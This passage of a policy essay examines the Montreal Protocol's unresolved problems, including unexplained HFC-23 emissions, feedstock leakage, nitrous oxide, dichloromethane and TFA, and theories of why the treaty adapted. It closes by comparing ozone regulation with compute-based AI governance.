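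Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) show in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* that the two methods differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. The gap began to widen in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within four or five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported capturing or destroying over 15,000 tonnes a year more than before, which should have cut emissions sharply, but emissions rose.

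Montzka and colleagues list as a possible cause that plants destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported, but their figures also show that plants destroyed a lot of it. In 2023, HFC-23 emissions equalled 1.1% of HCFC-22 production, about half of what they would have been if plants had released all their HFC-23. The Multilateral Fund expects about 0.1% from a plant that meets the Kigali standard.

The gap may also have a financial cause. Factories in developing countries used to earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 under a UN scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, which also verified the destruction. The market for those credits ended in 2015, the year the gap appeared. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish what happened inside any factory. When delegates asked about this in November 2025, TEAP called any link speculative, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

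Some plants may report honestly and still miss emissions. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel describes an operator who tests the main vent four times a year. If the gas is going to the incinerator each time, the operator can report zero for the whole year. Another operator might count any reading below the instrument's detection limit as zero. HFC-23 can also leave in the hydrochloric acid that HCFC-22 plants produce and sell. If that acid contained 0.02% HFC-23 and no plant removed it first, about 700 tonnes a year would leave plants worldwide this way.

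The national figures for 2024 are uneven. China reported 938 tonnes from 23 facilities, the United States 57 tonnes from 10 and the European Union 1.5 tonnes from 4. India reported zero, as it had for its five facilities in each of the previous three years. TEAP could not fully explain these differences using the information governments had submitted. Plants vary in size and design, but measurement methods probably vary too.

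Some other fluorinated gases turn into HFC-23 as they break down in the air, but this explains very little of the gap between reported and measured emissions. Two laboratory studies in 2025 helped halve the upper limit for this source, to about 215 tonnes a year. An unknown industrial source remains possible, although TEAP has looked for one that started or grew quickly around 2015 and found none.

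### Where the emissions come from

Readings at Gosan put emissions from eastern China at 5,600 ± 700 tonnes in 2023, when China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for about 40% of the global gap. Measurements in southern China support a figure of this size, though with a wider margin of error. Emissions from eastern China peaked at about 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and their fall since then explains most of the global decline over that period.

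Ten other countries with estimates based on air measurements, including South Korea, Japan, Britain and Germany, together emitted about 400 tonnes more than they reported. The source of the remaining gap, roughly 7,000 tonnes, has not been located.

No such estimates exist after 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. These five countries accounted for only about 7% of the HFC-23 that plants reported generating in 2023, or some 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, three-quarters of the unlocated emissions would remain unexplained. The rest could come from parts of China that the stations do not cover, from HFC-23 that plants generate but do not report, or from a source that nobody has identified.

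### Why the response has been weaker

The HFC-23 problem is at least as large as the CFC-11 one was. Using the treaty's own warming potentials, the two compare as follows:

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess began | About 2013 | 2015 |
| Unexplained emissions a year | 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes | About 10,000 tonnes |
| Equivalent in carbon dioxide | About 60 million tonnes | About 150 million tonnes |
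| Share traced to eastern China | At least 40–60% | 40 ± 10% |
| Outcome | Emissions back to their earlier level in 2019 | Still unexplained in 2026 |

So far the parties have mostly asked for more reports. The panels delivered them in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each report added a year of data and left the main finding unchanged. IISD counted the 2024 talks on HFC-23 among the most heated of that year's meeting. By 2025 some delegates were asking what another update would achieve, but the parties ordered one and invited governments to explain their methods. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements, and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

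Weak evidence cannot fully explain this caution. The excess of HFC-23 over the reported figure for eastern China is 4,700 ± 700 tonnes, which is more precise than the 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes that Rigby's team found for CFC-11.

The legal difference is probably more important. Making CFC-11 for foam was illegal everywhere after 2010, so any new production put some country in breach. Releasing HFC-23 is a breach only if destroying it was practicable, and the parties have never defined "practicable" numerically. EIA argues that the gap between reported and observed emissions raises concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment, but no government can point to a limit that another has plainly exceeded.

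The two cases also differ in who is suspected. China could treat the CFC-11 makers as criminals who had deceived the state, and it lost little by closing them down. HFC-23 comes mainly from large, licensed chemical plants, and governments submit the emissions figures themselves, so a government that acknowledged a large error would be admitting that its own official reports were wrong. TEAP is not allowed to judge national regulations, so it cannot pursue the matter, and only an inspection could establish what a particular plant releases.

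Still, the gap could narrow under a technical standard that China's environment ministry issued in December 2025. The standard, in force since March 2026, sets out how HCFC-22 plants must calculate and report their HFC-23 emissions. If China's reported emissions rise towards the Gosan figures over the next few years, that will suggest that poor measurement explains much of the gap. That explanation will be much harder to defend if reported emissions stay below 1,000 tonnes while the air readings remain high.

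### Gaps in the network

The monitoring stations were not placed to check compliance with a treaty, and large areas of Asia, Africa and South America have no station close enough to locate a source. Regional estimates of HFC-23 together cover only 43% of global emissions. A new illegal factory in one of the unmonitored areas would still raise the global total, but scientists might be unable to tell which continent it was on.

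Parts of the existing system are also at risk. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed eliminating the NOAA research office that includes the laboratory that runs one of the two global networks, although Congress kept the office funded for 2026. Several satellite instruments that measure chlorine and other gases in the stratosphere are near retirement, and the 2022 assessment warned that without replacements, changes in the ozone layer would become harder to explain. The World Meteorological Organization says the number of ground stations that track ozone itself is also falling (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Those stations measure the ozone layer's recovery, so losing them would not by itself hide an illegal factory.

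For several years the parties have been trying to add monitoring stations. By July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat and an advisory committee had made progress in identifying suitable sites and had begun informal talks with the governments concerned. The Multilateral Fund was preparing pilot projects, and the Secretariat was developing a tool to estimate what a station would cost in a given country. Funding so far has been small. For 2026 the parties let the Secretariat use up to $100,000 from its cash balance for monitoring work.

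In November 2026 delegates discussed new stations in underrepresented regions, particularly in the global South. They also discussed who would govern and pay for the stations, who would share the data and who would be liable. They could not agree on operating arrangements for the host countries, and the meeting ended without a decision.

A government has some reason to hesitate before hosting a station, since the readings might provide evidence against its own factories or a neighbour's. The station need not be in the country under suspicion. Gosan, in South Korea, detected emissions from eastern China. But this works only where the wind regularly carries air from one country to instruments in another. To monitor the interior of a large country, scientists need a station inside it and a government willing to let them publish the readings.

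## Chemicals and emissions the treaty has not brought under control

Better monitoring would help the parties trace emissions of unknown origin, but it would do little about sources that scientists have already identified and no limit covers. Several of these sources do more damage each year than the illegal CFC-11 did, and most are lawful.

### Feedstocks

A factory that turns carbon tetrachloride into a refrigerant uses up the carbon tetrachloride, so the parties saw little reason to limit this use. In the London Amendment of 1990, they excluded any amount "entirely used as feedstock" from the definition of production. In 1992 they decided that insignificant quantities escaping during manufacture do not count as controlled substances, but did not say how much is insignificant.

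The figure people usually quote in defence of the exemption came later, in 1994, when TEAP estimated that well-designed and well-managed plants lose about 0.5% of what they produce. The average plant presumably lost more. TEAP also expected total feedstock emissions to fall by 2000. That was a sensible forecast at the time, because the main feedstock was carbon tetrachloride, used mainly to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which developed countries were about to ban.

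The chemical industry has found new uses for ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Reported feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 (Reimann et al.), from 744,000 tonnes to almost 2 million (Environmental Investigation Agency). The agency, a campaign group, adds that factories made a greater mass of ozone-depleting chemicals in 2024, counting feedstocks, than 30 years earlier. Some are used to make Teflon and other fluoropolymers, including one in electric car batteries, and halon 1301 is used to make the insecticide fipronil. The Kigali Amendment has also increased demand for carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting chemical used to make HFOs, the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs.

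Carbon tetrachloride emissions were also the first strong sign that the 0.5% leakage estimate was wrong. After 2010, when all uses that release the gas were supposed to have ended, emissions stayed at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year. A 0.5% leak, the carbon tetrachloride that forms as a by-product of making PVC plastic, and seepage from landfills and old industrial sites did not add up to that much. Researchers closed the gap by raising the leakage estimate to 4.3% (2% during production and 2.3% during use).

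For the other feedstocks, scientists divided the emissions they inferred from the air by the production that governments reported, and got 2 to 4%. A separate estimate, built up from the stages of the process, falls within that range:

- 2.5% escapes during production
- 0.5% escapes during distribution
- 0.6% escapes while the feedstock is being converted into the final product

The total emission rate for feedstock is 3.6%. At a rate of 0.5%, 2 million tonnes of feedstock would release 10,000 tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that actual emissions in 2024, including by-products, were 88,000 tonnes, which would harm ozone as much as 33,000 tonnes of CFC-11. That is about two and a half times the extra CFC-11 that alarmed the parties in 2018.

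### Seven more years

Reimann and colleagues then asked how much this leakage matters for recovery. They estimated past emissions from measurements at stations around the world and projected production of each feedstock to 2100. They assumed, for example, that production of carbon tetrachloride will grow by 4% a year until 2034 and then level off, and that feedstocks used only for HFCs will decline as the Kigali limits tighten. They ran the projection with three rates of leakage from 2024 onwards and calculated EESC, the measure of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, for the middle latitudes:

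| Scenario | Leakage | Emissions in 2050, as thousand tonnes of CFC-11 | EESC returns to its 1980 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 3.6% for most feedstocks, 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride | 63 | 2073 |
| Low | 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| Zero | None | 15 | 2065 |

The emissions column includes gas from old equipment and other sources, and emissions started at 90 in 2024. The seven-year delay is the difference between the first two rows, with a range of 6 to 11 years. The last two rows differ by only one year, so the exemption would have been nearly harmless if every plant had performed as well as TEAP's good ones.

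These dates are for chlorine and bromine. Ozone should recover sooner over most of the world because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Antarctic ozone is also projected to recover in 2066, but the matching date is a coincidence.

The 2022 scientific assessment found that ending all feedstock emissions would bring recovery forward by almost four years, while the new study implies eight. Part of the difference probably comes from the new study's assumptions about growth in production, and nobody can forecast demand for refrigerants and battery plastics to 2050 with much confidence. Still, most of the uncertainties that Reimann and colleagues discuss would make the delay longer. If all feedstock production kept growing until 2050 at the pace of the last decade, the delay would be well over ten years. TEAP's fire committee could match its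 halon 1301 figures to atmospheric measurements only by assuming that 26% of the feedstock escapes. Reimann and colleagues considered the evidence for this inconclusive and used 3.6%, but the higher rate would add another four years.

The study's carbon tetrachloride budget is weaker. Even with the higher leakage rate, it has to include 21,000 tonnes a year from old sites and unexplained sources, an amount the study assumes will shrink by 5% a year. So scientists have not fully accounted for emissions of this gas, although feedstock use is clearly a large part of the total.

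### What the parties have done about feedstocks

Governments must report how much feedstock they produce and use, but not how much escapes. In 2024 the parties adopted a decision on minimising feedstock emissions and invited governments to send information. At their November 2025 meeting they tried to go slightly further but failed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

The proposal would have invited governments to provide emissions data voluntarily and asked TEAP for an update. Some delegates objected to the extra work. One pointed out that the Protocol's definition of production excludes feedstocks, and asked what the proposal was for. Others said that some of the data belonged under the UN climate convention, or that nobody had shown that feedstocks caused the higher emissions. The sponsors dropped the paragraphs inviting emissions data. They also offered to replace a reference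 to halon 1301 and fipronil with general wording about processes with "exceptionally high emissions factors". Delegates could not agree on the new wording or on whether TEAP should model the effect on the ozone layer, and the talks ended with no decision.

The study by Reimann and colleagues appeared five months later and provided much of that modelling. But the July 2026 working group had no separate agenda item on feedstocks, and the Ozone Secretariat does not list a feedstock decision among the main results of the November meeting.

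The parties would probably need an amendment to limit feedstocks, because an adjustment only changes the limits on production, and the treaty's definition of production excludes feedstocks. A narrower option is to decide that leaks above some percentage count as ordinary production, since gas that leaks has not been "entirely used". For most of these chemicals the production limit in developed countries is zero, so any plant over the threshold would put its government in breach. That would create a powerful incentive to reduce leaks, but it also makes governments with large chemical industries unlikely to agree soon. A requirement to measure and report leaks would be a more realistic start. It needs only a decision, but the parties could not agree even on a voluntary version.

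### Nitrous oxide

In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann of NOAA reported in *Science* that human emissions of nitrous oxide did more damage to ozone than those of any other single gas, once each was weighted by its ozone depletion potential. Some of the gas turns into nitric oxide in the stratosphere, and nitric oxide destroys ozone in a two-step cycle like chlorine's. The researchers put its ODP at only 0.017, but people release about 10 million tonnes a year:

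10,000,000 × 0.017 = 170,000 ODP-tonnes.

Scientists had worked out how nitrous oxide depletes ozone by the early 1970s, before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1985, governments listed it in an annex to the Vienna Convention as a gas to study, but they have never limited it under the Protocol.

Most human emissions of nitrous oxide come from farming, where soil bacteria convert part of the nitrogen in fertiliser and manure into the gas. The Protocol's method of counting production, imports and exports does not work for these emissions, because the gas forms in the soil rather than in a factory. A government could limit fertiliser instead, but crops need nitrogen and no other element can replace it. Farmers can waste less fertiliser, for instance by applying it when plants are growing fastest, but this would reduce emissions, not end them.

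In July 2026, Lesotho proposed only that the science and technology panels assess nitrous oxide. According to the Ozone Secretariat's report, Lesotho's representative told the working group that nitrous oxide emissions now equalled those of all controlled ozone-depleting substances combined. Lesotho withdrew the proposal the same week to consult other African governments first, but it still led to what Earth Negotiations Bulletin called a heated debate.

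Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several others, argued that developing countries were already stretched by their HFC and HCFC deadlines, that many depended on agriculture, and that other conventions were better suited to dealing with nitrous oxide. Earth Negotiations Bulletin also reports that Russia denied any connection between the gas and atmospheric ozone, and said a European air pollution treaty already covered it. The first claim contradicts half a century of research. The second appears to confuse nitrous oxide with nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, which the treaty's protocol on nitrogen limits from engines and power plants.

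Bahrain's argument about other conventions is better, since the climate treaties do cover nitrous oxide, which is also a strong greenhouse gas. But they covered HFCs too, and the parties still added those to the Protocol. The difference is that the Protocol's institutions have expertise in the refrigerant industry but no particular expertise in farming.

Switzerland suggested splitting the problem, noting that nitrous oxide also has industrial uses that could fall within the Protocol's scope. Factories also emit the gas as a by-product of making nitric acid for fertiliser and adipic acid for nylon, and they can destroy it before it leaves the stack. The parties could write a rule for these factories like the one for HFC-23, but it would require an amendment and would not cover farm emissions.

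### Short-lived chlorine compounds

Dichloromethane is a solvent and paint stripper that contains two chlorine atoms and lasts about six months in the air. The governments that drew up the original list of chemicals concentrated on gases that survive for years, because a gas that breaks down in months was thought to deliver very little chlorine to the stratosphere. Very little of the dichloromethane emitted does reach the stratosphere, but industry now emits around a million tonnes a year. The 2022 assessment attributed about 4% of stratospheric chlorine to dichloromethane and similar short-lived gases. Down To Earth's *A slow healing* reports that Canadian and British researchers found that rising emissions of these gases are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

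Dichloromethane would legally be one of the simpler additions to the treaty. Chemical companies make it and sell it by the tonne, so governments could count it as they count CFCs. One technical difficulty is that the treaty assigns each chemical a single ozone depletion potential (ODP). This works for a CFC, which does the same damage wherever it escapes because it has years to mix through the atmosphere. Dichloromethane does more damage if it escapes near the tropics, where rising air can carry it to the stratosphere within weeks, than if it escapes in northern Europe, so any single value would be too high for some countries and too low for others.

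Dichloromethane is also used to make HFC-32, the refrigerant that many countries are choosing for new air conditioners. If the parties listed the chemical but kept the feedstock exemption, this growing use would not count toward the limit.

So far, the parties have asked for information, in decisions in 2023 and 2024. Waiting does less harm with dichloromethane than with carbon tetrachloride, which lasts about 30 years in the air. If the world stopped emitting dichloromethane, nearly all of it would be gone from the air within about three years.

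### Gas in old equipment

The limits also do not cover the gas still held in old refrigerators, foams and fire extinguishers. Ending all emissions immediately could bring forward the ozone layer's recovery by 16 years, and most of that gain would come from preventing the release of this stored gas.

The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* examines why the projected recovery date for equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. Leaks from old equipment and emissions from feedstocks caused part of the delay. The parties could not have prevented all of it, because some came from better models and revised estimates of how long the gases last.

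Money is the obstacle to destroying these gases, which continue to leak from equipment. Nobody disputes that they do harm, and the technology to destroy them exists. But someone has to collect small amounts of gas from millions of machines, store it and take it to a suitable plant, and many developing countries have no such plant. Sending the gas abroad means complying with rules on hazardous waste. The Multilateral Fund is paying for 127 developing countries to draw up inventories and plans, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but TEAP's May 2026 funding estimate left out the cost of acting on them. In 2025 the parties ordered a study, due at their 2027 meeting, of how much unwanted refrigerant exists and which plants could take it from other countries.

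Carbon credits could pay for some of the work. The Environmental Investigation Agency opposes them, partly because companies once had an incentive to make extra HFC-23 so they could be paid to destroy it. TEAP's fire committee worries that credits for destroying HFCs could reward companies for destroying gas that others still need. The problem is worse for halon 1301, because aircraft rely on recycled stocks, and destroying those stocks means airlines will ask for new production sooner.

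### Trifluoroacetic acid

The newest refrigerants raise a question about persistent pollution, which is separate from ozone depletion and largely separate from climate change. HFO-1234yf, now common in car air conditioners, hardly warms the planet because it breaks down within days or weeks. It turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes into rivers, soil and drinking water. Some HFCs and HCFCs also form TFA, in smaller proportions. TFA does not break down in any ordinary environment, so concentrations rise for as long as emissions continue.

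TFA belongs to the PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds often called forever chemicals. Under a widely used definition, so do HFO-1234yf and HFC-134a. Assessors disagree about how worried people should be, as the Environmental Investigation Agency reports:

- The Protocol's own Environmental Effects Assessment Panel has concluded that the risk to people from TFA in the environment is currently insignificant.
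- The European Chemicals Agency recently concluded that TFA should be classified as toxic to reproduction in category 1B, the class for substances that experts presume harmful to humans, mainly from animal studies. It also considers TFA very persistent and very mobile.

The European classification and the panel's conclusion can both be right, because the classification describes a hazard, meaning what a substance can do at some dose, while the panel judged the risk at the low doses people now receive. That conclusion could stop being true, though, because doses are rising and there is no practical way to remove TFA from the environment. By one estimate, removing it from Europe's drinking water alone would cost €14 billion to €15 billion a year. There is also very little research on long exposure to low doses.

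The Environmental Investigation Agency wants countries to skip HFOs and go straight to propane, carbon dioxide and ammonia. It accuses TEAP of dwelling on the drawbacks of PFAS restrictions and neglecting the reasons for them. TEAP worries that broad restrictions could slow the spread of heat pumps, which replace gas boilers. Propane is flammable and ammonia is toxic, so neither suits every building, but companies have recently introduced large propane heat pumps, which weakens TEAP's case.

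The parties deliberately left HFOs out of the Kigali Amendment, so they would need another amendment to limit them, and a legal reason to adopt it. They had such a reason for HFCs, which damage the climate, because the Vienna Convention mentions climate. Contamination of drinking water with TFA, a persistent acid, is a separate harm from ozone depletion and climate damage, and chemicals regulators in Europe and elsewhere already consider it their responsibility. The environmental panel will cover TFA and PFAS in its 2026 assessment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

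### Rockets, satellites and sulphur

The same assessment covers rocket launches and satellites. Some rocket fuels release chlorine or soot directly into the stratosphere, and satellites that burn up on re-entry leave metal particles there. In the 1970s scientists studied the exhaust of the planned Space Shuttle, but launches were few and the treaty's drafters made no provision for them. Launches are now far more frequent, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) lists falling satellite debris among the new threats to ozone.

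Proposals to cool the planet by injecting sulphur into the stratosphere raise a similar problem. The sulphur would form droplets that could activate chlorine much as polar clouds do. The parties adopted a decision on the subject in 2023, and the panels are studying it, but the Protocol limits only listed chemicals, and sulphur dioxide is not listed.

### What stood in the way

| Source | Main obstacle | Tool needed |
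|---|---|---|
| Feedstock leaks | The definition of production | Amendment for limits; a decision for reporting |
| Nitrous oxide from farms | A different industry, no full substitute for nitrogen, and the climate treaties' claim | Amendment, with a new way of counting |
| Nitrous oxide from factories | The climate treaties' claim | Amendment |
| Dichloromethane and similar gases | Early doubt that they reached the stratosphere; ODPs that vary by place | Amendment |
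| Gas in old equipment | Cost, and limits that stop at production | A decision with funding; amendment for a binding duty to collect |
| TFA from HFOs | Dispute over the harm; chemicals regulators' claim | Amendment for limits; a decision to steer funding |
| Rockets and re-entry | A different industry; early science | Amendment or another treaty |
| Sulphur injection | No large-scale use yet; no agreement on who should govern it | None for now; later an amendment or another treaty |

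An adjustment would not solve any of these problems, and scientific doubt is the main obstacle in only a few of the rows.

Since 1987 the parties have added eight chemicals or groups of chemicals to the treaty, from carbon tetrachloride in 1990 to HFCs in 2016. All eight come from companies that make compounds of chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Methyl bromide comes closest to an exception, because its users were farmers, but chemical companies made and sold it, and the parties exempted its largest remaining use.

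However, the parties have not limited feedstocks, dichloromethane or HFOs, even though all of these come from the same chemical industry as the substances they have limited. One likely reason is that chemical companies accepted many of the earlier limits when they had a replacement to sell. HFOs are the current replacement, and carbon tetrachloride is a feedstock for making them. HFCs were in much the same position in the 1990s, and the parties did not limit them until HFOs were on the market.

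## Why the treaty could adapt, and whether AI shares those conditions

The parties mostly limited chemicals when companies had substitutes to sell, which suggests one reason the treaty could adapt. Scholars have proposed several others, usually with CFCs in mind. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because another treaty could copy the panels and voting rules, but these might achieve little if the economics of the chemical industry were the main reason the treaty could adapt.

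### Experts and producers

The political scientist Peter Haas argues in *Introduction* (1992) that governments that do not understand a technical problem cannot easily tell where their interests lie, so they ask specialists. If the specialists agree with each other and gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, they can shape what governments want. Haas calls such a group an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal, so scientists who agree only on the facts do not qualify.

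Haas applied the idea to ozone in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. In his account, their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC maker, because other governments and companies then had to respond. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve.

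In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began running standard atmospheric models with rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company publicly supported international limits. In March 1988, less than a week after a major scientific review confirmed that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont's management agreed to stop making CFCs. Its executives said they had based the decision on science alone.

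*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that money had a lot to do with producers' support for a worldwide limit on CFCs. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had been a poor business since the late 1970s. Americans had stopped buying CFC spray cans, which left factories with spare capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had already identified several alternatives, but the eventual substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much, and customers would not pay that while CFCs were freely available. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes. Only a few large companies had the skills and capital to supply it, and buyers had little reason to resist, since the gas makes up a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

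DuPont, however, preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it supported the treaty's 1987 terms partly to avoid stricter American rules. It had dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when forecasts of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to regulate. Substitutes were worth developing only under a threat of regulation, so the profit motive cannot explain where that threat came from.

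Events after 1987 give better evidence of producers' influence. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, found that companies disagreed about what should replace CFCs. DuPont, Elf Atochem of France and Montedison of Italy expanded their production of HCFCs while developing HFCs. Britain's ICI moved more decisively into HFCs and urged its government to support an early switch. By the early 1990s, European governments except France's wanted to phase out certain substitutes faster than the United States did, although the Europeans had been more cautious in the mid-1980s. These governments all had the same scientific assessments, but their positions broadly followed their own chemical companies' investments.

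### Benefits, costs and trade

A government may also support a treaty because it expects to gain far more than it spends. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this case for the United States. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, uses these EPA estimates from the time, with money in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All parties comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
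| Costs to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer. On these figures, the treaty returned about $170 for every dollar Americans spent, while acting alone would have returned $65. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by shirking no matter what the others do. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all the effect of its own cuts by 2100.

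There is little reason to trust the exact numbers. Sunstein also gives rough global figures from a Canadian study, with benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. That is less than a third of the benefit EPA calculated for the United States alone, although EPA looked a century further ahead. But the benefits exceed the costs in both studies, and Sunstein is explaining what officials believed. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers did help settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration in 1987.

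Sunstein's account explains Europe's position less well. Europeans get skin cancer too, yet their governments argued for a freeze when the United States wanted deep cuts. Sunstein accepts that developing countries needed payments before they would make cuts, and suggests that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to gain because the cancer risk falls mainly on people with light skin. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein, in comparing ozone depletion with climate change, underestimates how many more activities cause climate change and how many more measures it requires. The number of industries that have to change may matter separately from the total cost.

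The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the ozone treaty's success partly to credible sanctions. Without them, a limit in one country could move production to another. DuPont warned that CFC production might relocate to countries outside the agreement, but the trade bans made such a move unattractive. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that every treaty can use such bans, because strong trade restrictions for climate may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead.

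Sunstein and Barrett may both be right, but about different countries. A country that gains by acting alone needs no threat to join, but a country that expects to gain little might stay out unless threatened.

### Finding out what is possible

Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives technology assessment a much larger role. He describes a feedback loop in which a new limit pushed companies to look for alternatives, and their engineers then told the technology panel what had worked. The parties learned that deeper cuts were feasible and tightened the limit, which gave companies a reason to search harder. Use of the chemicals fell faster than even optimists had predicted.

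Falkner would put the companies at the start of that loop. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes on substitutes, so they depended on industry to learn what was feasible, which gave companies what he calls technological power. The testing of substitutes supports both views. Thirteen CFC producers set up joint programmes in 1987 and 1988 to check whether new chemicals were toxic or environmentally harmful, while competing fiercely to sell them. In 1988 observers did not expect large-scale production of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990.

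Companies also have a reason to say that nothing can be done, and Charles Sabel and David Victor try to explain why this tactic failed. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?* (2020), they write that the treaty's founders agreed on a direction and a rough first target without knowing whether anyone could meet it. The founders left the search for alternatives to people in each sector, such as foams or solvents, had expert committees compare the results, and loosened deadlines where the search failed. Companies searched under the threat of exclusion from the market, which Sabel and Victor call a penalty default. A company that insisted no alternative existed risked losing its customers if a rival found one. Their example is the switch to CFC-free inhalers.

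The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni doubts that this model is so promising. In *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation*, she asks why the lessons of Montreal have done so little for the climate in three decades. One possible answer is that the sector committees depended on conditions that climate policy lacked.

### Four chemicals as a test

Nearly every explanation fits CFCs, so the other chemicals are more informative:

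| Explanation | CFCs | Methyl bromide | HFCs | Nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expert knowledge | Fits | Experts agreed on the harm, but growers kept exemptions for 12 years | Experts agreed years before governments acted | Poor fit: strong science, no limit |
| Producers gain from substitutes | Fits | Partial fit: substitutes existed, but growers bore much of the cost | Fits: limits came once HFOs were on sale | Fits: nobody sells a substitute for nitrogen |
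| Benefits far above costs | Fits the United States better than Europe | No comparable figures | No comparable figures | Large harm was not enough |
| Trade measures | Help explain why states joined | Did not prevent exemptions | Ban starts only in 2033 | Farm emissions are not a traded product |
| Technology assessment | Fits | Helped shrink yearly exemptions; quarantine use continued | Showed which proposals cost least | The proposal for a new assessment was withdrawn |
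| Sector problem-solving under threat of a ban | Fits | Fits: use fell where exemptions expired | Partial fit: limits never reach zero | Fits: no ban in prospect |

The parties have never limited nitrous oxide, although the science is well established and the damage is large, so neither expert agreement nor serious harm is enough to make them act. Haas could reply that ozone scientists and farming experts have never formed a community with a common policy goal. That may be true, but one could say the same of any problem that governments ignore, which makes his theory hard to test.

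Methyl bromide is the closest thing to an experiment. American growers' yearly exemptions fell to zero, while quarantine use, which has no deadline, hardly changed, even though the same panel reported alternatives for both groups. The contrast suggests that information about alternatives has little effect unless someone stands to lose by ignoring it. It does not prove that Sabel and Victor are right, because quarantine is a harder case.

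For HFCs, the timing favours producers. Companies that had invested in HFOs also kept lobbying after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment. The Intercept (2018) reports that executives of Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, met the head of the EPA in May 2017 to discuss its HFOs. The company wanted the agency's help promoting them and holding off more environmentally friendly coolants. Producers' commercial interest in selling substitutes, which helped to end the use of one generation of chemicals, can therefore also delay the move to better ones.

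The HFC trade ban may have influenced governments even though it has not taken effect. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) reports that American industry still wants to avoid losing access to foreign markets under Kigali. But the trade rules mainly explain why states join and ratify, not which chemicals the parties choose to control.

The explanation that holds up best combines two of the rival accounts: companies could sell a substitute, and governments made it risky to keep selling the old product. Experts and technology panels helped make the threat believable and showed companies how to respond. It is impossible to tell from one treaty how much each part contributed, because the ozone hole, DuPont's change of position, the American cost estimates, the trade bans and the first panel reports all came between 1985 and 1990. Nitrous oxide from farms had no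 substitute, no small group of producers and no product to ban, so the failure to control it cannot show which of these mattered most.

### Measuring AI risk

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ greatly, because learning that a policy will not transfer is informative. The same is true of comparing AI with ozone, where the most obvious difference is in measurement.

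Under the ozone treaty, countries multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its fixed ozone depletion potential. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, favoured compute as a target for regulation because chips are physical and detectable, and every kind of AI needs them. They suggested a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, above which only one international facility could train models. The main weakness, which they acknowledged, is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

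A kilogram of CFC-11 will destroy about as much ozone three years from now as it does today, but the compute needed for a given AI ability can fall as algorithms improve. As an illustration, if it halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 1.25 × 10²³ in three years, an eighth of a ceiling set at 10²⁴. Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would have to guess how quickly algorithms were improving.

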